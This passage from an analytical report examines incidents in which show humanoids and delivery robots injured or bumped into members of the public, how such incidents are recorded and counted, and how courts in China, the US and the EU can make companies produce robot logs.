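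"Attack" is a worse word because it implies a target, and a motion-tracking controller that receives only a reference motion and the state of the robot's body cannot aim at anyone. TVB uses the word for the Urumqi incident.

The OECD's AI-generated entry *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* reports that in September 2026 a customer pushed a humanoid robot, which responded by kicking and punching until several employees restrained it and switched it off. The entry does not establish whether the robot was autonomous or remotely controlled.

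The cause is undetermined, but at least three explanations involve no hostility. When someone shoves a humanoid, it takes quick steps and may swing its arms to stay upright, which at close range can look like hitting back. The robot may also have been running a boxing routine when the customer pushed it, or an employee may have started one as a joke or by accident. The injury is uncertain too, because the entry lists physical injury as the type of harm but its explanation refers to "realized harm or risk of harm". This report counts the case because of that label, but it is among the weakest cases counted.

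### A wrong button and a child at the controls

Some show robots have hurt people while someone was driving them, rather than during a routine. In the earliest example, a robot broke a glass panel at the Shenzhen trade fair in November 2016, and falling shards cut a visitor's ankle. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 217* names Evolver as the developer.

The fair's organisers and the manufacturer both blamed the employee who pressed the wrong button. According to 方, the manufacturer added that the employee did not press stop in time.

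That delay is understandable, because someone who believes they have pressed "back" and sees the robot go forward may well press the same wrong button harder before thinking of the stop button. The manufacturer admitted that the open face cover had switched off the obstacle sensors, which points to a design problem. Many machines will not run with a cover open, because an open cover usually means that someone is working on them. This robot could still drive with its cover open, even though its obstacle sensors were off. A speed limit of a few centimetres per second with the cover open would have let staff move the robot and given them time to correct a mistake.

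The evidence for operator error is moderately strong. The manufacturer benefited from blaming a button press, but the organisers gave the same explanation, and the admission about the sensors reflected badly on the manufacturer.

In June 2026, a robot dog hurt a two-year-old girl's forehead outside a robot shop in Wuhan. Her family said another child was steering it, it suddenly ran into her when she crouched to play with it, and staff had given no warning. A shop assistant said an employee normally stands beside any child operating a robot, but did not know what had happened that day.

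By the family's account, this was operator error, but the evidence is weak because nobody else has described the collision. A child who has just picked up a remote control deserves very little of the blame. The shop contributed more by letting one child drive a robot among other children without a fence. It said afterwards that it would fence off an area for trying out the robots.

At a mall in Beijing, a fence kept children away from a robot dog when a customer who did not know the buttons made it leap into the air. The children, who were pressed against the fence, jumped back in fright, but Beijing Daily reports no injuries.

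### A business that anyone can enter

These accidents happened during a boom in robot rental in China. 中国新闻周刊 cites an estimate by the research firm iiMedia that the market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would exceed 10 billion in 2026. In 2025 a leading maker cut the price of a humanoid to 99,000 yuan (about $14,000), and some new models cost less than 10,000 yuan. Renting a robot costs a few hundred to a few thousand yuan a day, according to Beijing Daily.

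A man the magazine calls Huang Nan runs operations at an amusement park that owns several small humanoids and robot dogs. He told the magazine that anyone who can afford a robot can enter the business, and that a person with no experience can easily learn to operate one by remote control. A former rental operator said that a quick learner needs an hour or two. Operators of show robots in China need no licence, whereas drone pilots there need one for some kinds of flying.

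An hour or two is probably enough for an operator to learn which button starts which dance, but it is much less likely to teach them how far the robot travels in each dance, where its feet go during a spin, or what it does if someone interrupts it. The operator could learn these things by running each routine a few times in an empty room and marking on the floor the furthest points that the robot's hands and feet reach.

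Huang said there is no common standard, so operators do not know what they would have to do to comply. Responsibility is also divided. The former operator said he used to discuss the venue with the organisers before a show, but they handled security on the day. An operator may then assume that the organisers are watching the crowd, and the organisers may assume that the operator will not start a kick when a child is in front of the robot. In Xiangyang, the museum said Anda Chuangzhan was primarily responsible for safety on site, and Anda Chuangzhan referred questions about the cause to the museum.

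The boom makes it hard to judge whether shows are becoming more dangerous. If the number of shows grew tenfold, injuries would too, even if each show stayed as safe as before. Nobody appears to publish the number of shows, and small bumps seldom reach the news. The former operator had heard of colleagues whose robots had knocked into children.

### Where the crowd should stand

Huang complained that nobody has settled what a safe distance is. A rough minimum is not hard to work out. The distance from the robot's starting point to the barrier should be at least

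D = R + H + e + L

where R is how far the robot moves from its starting point during the routine, H is its height, in case it falls towards the crowd, e is an allowance for drift, and L is how far a spectator can lean over the barrier. For a robot 1.3 metres tall that stays within a metre of its starting point, with half a metre each for drift and leaning, D is 3.3 metres. These are illustrative values, and a raised arm would add a little to the robot's height when it falls. They are still much larger than the gap at a show where children stand in a ring around the robot.

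Tape is a weak barrier at that distance, as the Linyi incident showed. Beijing Daily visited several malls and scenic areas in 2026 and found that some had fixed fences, others used tape, and a few had only staff asking people to keep back. Zhou recommends rigid barriers for any show with kicks or swinging arms, a stop button within easy reach, and enforced limits on the robot's force and range of movement.

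The stop button is of limited use during a spinning kick, which may last about a second, because an operator needs much of that time to notice a child and react. The robot is also on one leg, so cutting its power could drop it onto the child. It would be better to intervene just before each kick, when both feet are on the ground. The robot could wait until the operator pressed a second button to confirm that the space was clear, or until a simple distance sensor found nothing within reach. The sensor would not have to recognise a child or predict her movements. The chess robot in Moscow might not have injured the boy's finger if it had made a similar check each time before lowering its arm.

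Beijing's economic development zone began a trial approval scheme for robot performances in August 2026. It covers the company, the robot and venue management, and requires registered safety officers. Fixed venues are to have electronic fences that keep the robots inside the performance area. Such a fence would help in a case like Chengdu, where the robot went to the spectators, but it would not stop a child from entering the area. A draft national plan for humanoid robots aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including some on safety.

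Huang's park already takes its own precautions. It has four regular operators, all trained, and sends a safety attendant with the operator to every show. Its robots make no large or fast movements while interacting with children, and staff move the crowd back before a robot makes a large movement.

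## What the counts, reports and courts can show

Most of the cases above became public because a journalist reported them. Journalists favour stories about injured children, humanoid robots and incidents caught on video, so a minor injury that nobody filmed is unlikely to make the news. The known causes are skewed too, because the company usually decides whether to explain an incident. Companies have more reason to stay silent about injuries than about broken glass, since explaining an injury can create evidence for a lawsuit. Serve and Coco gave causes for two broken bus shelters and a crushed robot, whereas Starship has not explained why its robot reversed into Trudy Perez.

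### Who writes the records

No single register covers robots that hurt members of the public, so a count has to combine records made for other purposes.

| Record | Who enters a case | Evidence behind it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Members of the public, whose submissions join a queue for editors | Mostly news articles | Incidents that no outlet covered |
| OECD incident monitor | Software that summarises news articles | News articles | The same incidents, and details that the software gets wrong |
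| Recall notices | Makers and safety regulators | A known defect | Harm by robots that worked as designed |
| Hospital records | Doctors | The injury | Small injuries, and what the robot was doing |
| Police reports | Officers who attend | Witnesses and cameras | The robot's log, and incidents nobody calls about |
| Permit reports and complaint lines | Companies and residents | Usually one side's account | Contacts the company never hears of, and people who give up |

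Which cause of harm looks most common depends on the records used. Judging by recall notices, robots would seem to do harm mainly through faulty parts, like the sticking sensor shaft on Honda's mowers. A museum robot that kicks exactly as its routine requires would not appear in those notices, because it has no faulty part. News reports have the opposite bias, since a worn shaft is less newsworthy.

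The AI Incident Database is fairly careful about causes. Its entry on the Urumqi kick, based on five news reports, leaves the cause open and lists both motion control and teleoperation among the systems that may have been involved. Its dates are less reliable. For example, it dated the Perez case a year too late.

The OECD's monitor has the same problem with dates. Its entry on the Xiangyang kick, *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China*, is dated 29 August 2026, when the settlement was in the news, but the robot kicked the girl on 12 November 2025. The summary gives no date for the kick, so anyone counting entries by month would place it after the Urumqi kick of June 2026 instead of more than six months before. They would then count two kicks that summer instead of one, which would exaggerate any rise in accidents.

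The entry also attributes the incident to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", although the girl's mother and the museum agree that a staff member was controlling it. The OECD warns readers not to take such AI-generated text as its official view.

The number of entries also does not equal the number of incidents. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026) puts both bus-shelter crashes in one entry, though they involved different companies and had different causes. The monitor's Los Angeles entry probably repeats the cyclist's crash in Jersey City. Merged entries lower the total and repeated entries raise it, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

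### Ten phone calls about a scratch

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Li Gordon-Washington spent about half a day making perhaps ten phone calls after an Avride robot bumped into her in Philadelphia. Uber's support agent did not seem to know the robots were in the city. Avride offered to file a report with its insurer, though she did not want to make a claim. The state's consumer protection bureau told her the complaint was "a first" and sent her to the Philadelphia Parking Authority, which regulates Uber and Lyft but not the robots.

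The right office was the state transport department, PennDOT, which has an email address for such complaints. It can suspend a company that breaks the 24-hour reporting rule and ban one that cannot operate its robots safely. Avride reported the bump, but it is unclear whether the robot detected the contact or Avride learned of it from her call. If the robot did not detect it, similar contacts could go unreported when nobody calls.

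No federal agency appears to collect these complaints. The Consumer Product Safety Commission suggested contacting the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose spokesperson said that a slow robot that mostly uses pavements is not a motor vehicle and referred the question back to state and local authorities.

Chicago's permits also require companies to report injuries, as CBS News notes, but at least one injury there became public through the press. Anthony Jonas stumbled over a delivery robot, hit his eyelid on its flag and needed stitches, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). His account does not describe what the robot was doing, so the cause of the incident counts as undetermined.

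A Chicago resident, Josh Robertson, started a petition to pause the delivery robots and make the city provide more safety data. He says in ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions* that people have reported collisions with pedestrians, pets and cyclists. The petition has more than 4,300 signatures, and its incident form has received over 1,000 entries.

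Not all of those entries describe collisions. Some people used the form to voice worries about surveillance, according to No Sidewalk Bots' *Chicago sidewalks are for people* (2025), and others described robots getting in the way of emergency vehicles. If one entry in 50 described a real injury, there would be about 20 injuries, many more than the press has reported. But nobody seems to have published a check of the entries, so the true share could easily be much lower or higher.

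The number of entries also depends on publicity. Robertson's campaign hoped for 250 signatures and passed 1,000 on Thanksgiving Day 2025, two days after a television report on it. Changes in reporting can affect official records too. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a study of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a sudden rise in reports of broken instruments after mid-2012. It suggests that the manufacturer had changed how it reported them and that public concern had prompted more reports. A jump in reports about delivery robots could likewise mean only that people had learned where to send them.

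New Jersey's bicycle and pedestrian resource centre (NJDOT BPRC) lists inconsistent incident reporting as one of the gaps in government oversight of delivery robots. Consistent reporting would at least allow figures to be compared between cities.

### Studies that sort incidents by cause

No published study appears to count, by cause, how often service robots injure the public. The closest studies cover workplaces and operating theatres.

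*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* examined 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which operators were hurt while working with robots. The researchers identified each accident's direct cause, then looked for root causes in details such as the work procedure and the injured part of the body. Manufacturing accounted for 355 accidents, and services and construction together for 14. Service businesses used 11% of the industrial robots but had under 4% of the accidents. That low share covers only injuries to operators, so it would not include, for example, a child knocked down by a serving robot.

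*Toward Machine Risk Perception* covers humanoids, though in industrial tasks such as assembly and handing over tools. Its 126 events come from the videos mentioned earlier, 48 research papers and 15 industry reports. The two most common types were falls onto a person (18 events) and blows from an arm or the torso (15). The study labels 13 events (10.3%) as movements due to perception errors and seven (5.6%) as control or power faults.

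Perception errors may have caused more than the 13 events (10.3%) that the study lists under them, because its list mixes causes with outcomes. If a robot hits a worker it failed to detect, the event could be listed under perception errors or under arm strikes. The study also covered five leading models, including Atlas and Digit, and not the cheap show humanoids that have kicked children, so it does not support using 10.3% as the share of all humanoid accidents that perception errors cause.

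The study's findings on warning signs are more useful here. It found 241 signs, of which 29% concerned movement or balance, 18% perception and 15% human behaviour. At least two signs overlapped within roughly a second in about 73% of the accidents, which is a good reason to record contributing conditions as well as a primary cause.

Surgical robots are outside this report's scope, but makers and hospitals have reported problems with them for much longer. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* sorts reports on robots that help replace joints. Its figures for four systems add up to 139 reports. These include 35 (25%) about usability or human factors, 14 (10%) about mechanical failures, seven (5%) about software or computer failures, and 29 in a category for other or unclassified problems.

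Usability and human factors make up 42% of the reports on the MAKO system and 3% of those on NAVIO/Cori. Either the machines fail in different ways or their users report different things, and in both cases one company's robots are a poor guide to other companies' robots.

A duty to report does not guarantee an explanation either. For most of the deaths that *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* reviewed, the reports contained little or no information. If hospitals and large medical companies leave out the cause of a death, restaurants are unlikely to report the cause of a burn more fully.

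Some studies categorize failures but do not count them. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* defines a "fault" as anything that puts a robot into a wrong state, including poor lighting that interferes with its face recognition. The dull weather in Old Town would be a fault under that definition, although no part of the robot was broken, so a total of such faults cannot be used as a total of mechanical faults. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies of humanoid safety, most of them about preventing physical harm, but did not count accidents.

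### What a million miles can show

Calculating an incident rate requires the number of incidents and a measure of how much the robots were used. Companies seldom publish both. Avride, for example, told the Inquirer that it has no public data on how many incidents or complaints have involved its robots in the cities where they operate.

Coco came closest when it said that its crash in Old Town was the first time one of its robots had hit such a structure in more than a million miles. Suppose that crashes occur independently and at a constant rate, and that μ is the number to expect over a given distance. The probability of exactly k crashes is then

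P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

A million miles without a crash is good evidence only against rates above about three crashes per million miles. If the true rate were three, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no crashes, since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

With one crash, there is a range on both sides. The chance of seeing at most one is e^(−μ)(1 + μ), which falls to 5% when μ is 4.7. The chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ is 0.05. Coco's record is thus compatible with one crash in 20 million miles and with one in about 210,000. (This treats the million miles as fixed in advance, though Coco quoted the figure because a robot had just crashed.)

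The table shows the results of the same method for other records. The Chicago row is based on the assumption that Jonas was hurt in 2025, when Coco and Serve robots together drove nearly 30,000 miles in the city.

| Record | Simple estimate per million miles | Compatible rates per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Knightscope, 2016: no reported incident in 25,000 miles | 0 | Up to 120 |
| Any robot: no incident in a million miles | 0 | Up to 3 |
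| Coco: one crash into a structure in a million miles | 1 | 0.05 to 4.7 |
| Chicago, 2025: one publicly known injury in 30,000 miles | 33 | 1.7 to 160 |

Knightscope's record therefore looks much weaker. A rate of 120 incidents per million miles is one every 8,300 miles. At the robots' usual speed of about 1 mile per hour, one robot would take 8,300 hours to cover that distance, which is nearly a year of non-stop patrolling. The 25,000 miles without an incident were thus compatible with each robot having about one incident per year of continuous operation.

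The last two rows measure different kinds of harm, so they do not show that Chicago is more dangerous than Coco's other cities. A company can quote a very low rate by counting only a narrow kind of incident, such as hitting a bus shelter, which leaves out people tripped by its robots. The Chicago figure is also probably too low if other injuries went unreported, and one more injury would double the estimate.

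How serious the crashes seem also depends on the denominator. About 100 robots operate in Chicago, according to GRASP Lab, and two of them broke shelters within three days. That is one robot in 50, which sounds far worse than one crash in a million miles, although both figures include the Old Town crash.

Counting incidents per mile works reasonably well for delivery robots, though a mile outside a school when pupils are leaving is riskier than a mile at dawn. It makes little sense for a humanoid that kicks while standing in place, where incidents per performance would be a better measure. A major software update also makes a robot's earlier record a weaker guide to its current safety, because those miles were driven by what is in effect different software.

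### Who holds the log

Many individual cases would remain unexplained even with better statistics, because the companies usually hold the event logs and the injured person has a video at best. Zheng Fei, a law professor whom 方 interviewed, says this makes it harder for victims to prove what caused an injury and who was at fault.

The family in Xiangyang never received the robot's logs, while Knightscope cited its robot's data in its own defence. Serve and Coco told CBS News that their teams review "all evidence", including video, when someone reports a safety issue, so the companies are investigating themselves. In Philadelphia, a dispatcher on the city's 311 line suggested that Gordon-Washington file a police report to get the video, but she felt that would waste police resources.

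A company that controls the log can release it when it shows the robot was not at fault and withhold it otherwise. Silence is therefore weak evidence that the log is unfavourable, because lawyers often advise clients to say nothing whatever the facts, and a delivery robot's recordings may show passers-by who never agreed to be recorded. An independent investigator could protect their privacy by examining the recordings in confidence.

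### What a court can order

In *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, China's Supreme People's Court (2026) told lower courts on 7 September 2026 how to apply existing law to disputes about AI. Two of the opinion's 24 articles, which 方 quotes, bear directly on robot injuries. Article 9 makes manufacturers and sellers liable when a defect in an AI product causes harm. Article 17 lets people ask the court to collect evidence they cannot obtain for reasons outside their control, and lets the court collect evidence on its own initiative when necessary.

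A family like the one in Xiangyang could therefore ask a court to obtain the robot's log, though that family had already settled when the opinion appeared. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion makes no new law, but it carries considerable weight with the courts. It may at least make judges more willing to ask for such logs.

Victims have to choose which kind of claim to bring. For AI disputes in general, the opinion requires proof that the defendant was at fault, unless another law provides otherwise. Physical AI products come under product liability, where the victim has to prove a defect but not that the manufacturer was careless. The legal scholar Sun Haoliang (2026) says in *规则转译* that courts should judge a defect by the product's nature and use, its ability to learn, and how much control the user had over it.

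A humanoid that performs a stored kick as designed is less obviously defective than a robot with a jammed wheel, because its maker can answer that the operator chose the kick and the place. A victim may then have a stronger claim against the venue, which has its own legal duty to keep visitors safe. The Chaozhou court divided the loss on roughly that basis.

The opinion is more specific about cars. A court can require makers, sellers or operators to hand over true and complete event records to establish the cause of a road accident, according to *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (每经网, 2026). In copyright cases, developers may have to produce evidence about their training data, according to Zhao. A person hurt by a serving robot has to rely on the general rule in Article 17, and probably has to tell the judge which records to ask for.

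A court cannot obtain data that a robot never logged, and an opinion that makes no new law cannot require manufacturers to have their robots log it. A regulation in force in Hangzhou since May 2026 encourages companies to give each robot a code and to record its production, sale, maintenance and disposal. These records could show that a worn wheel was overdue for replacement, but they would not show whether the robot had detected a child.

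Liu Xi (2026), in *“临危甩锅”成历史！*, reports that Ji Xuehong, a car industry researcher, argues that whoever has more of the information should carry more of the burden of proof. Ji was speaking of cars, but Zheng suggests exploring a similar change for highly technical cases in which companies hold most of the evidence. This would give robot makers a reason to produce their logs. The burden should fall on whoever stores the data, though, because a restaurant that rents a robot may have no more access to its log than the customer does. A missing log should also count against the company responsible for keeping it, because a maker's safest policy would otherwise be to record as little as possible.

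In the United States, each side in a civil suit can normally demand relevant records from the other, so Perez's lawsuit could reveal Starship's data, though a settlement could keep it private. Pennsylvania and Chicago require notice of an incident, but neither appears to require the log.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 comes closer to what Ji proposes. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But the directive covers only products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the Tallinn bus in which passengers fell.

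Zhang Li, a law professor quoted by 方, wants accident reporting to be mandatory for humanoids in public places such as shopping malls, schools and care homes. For the reports to show accident rates and causes, companies would also have to state how many shows their robots gave or how far they drove, and keep the log from the minute around each contact.
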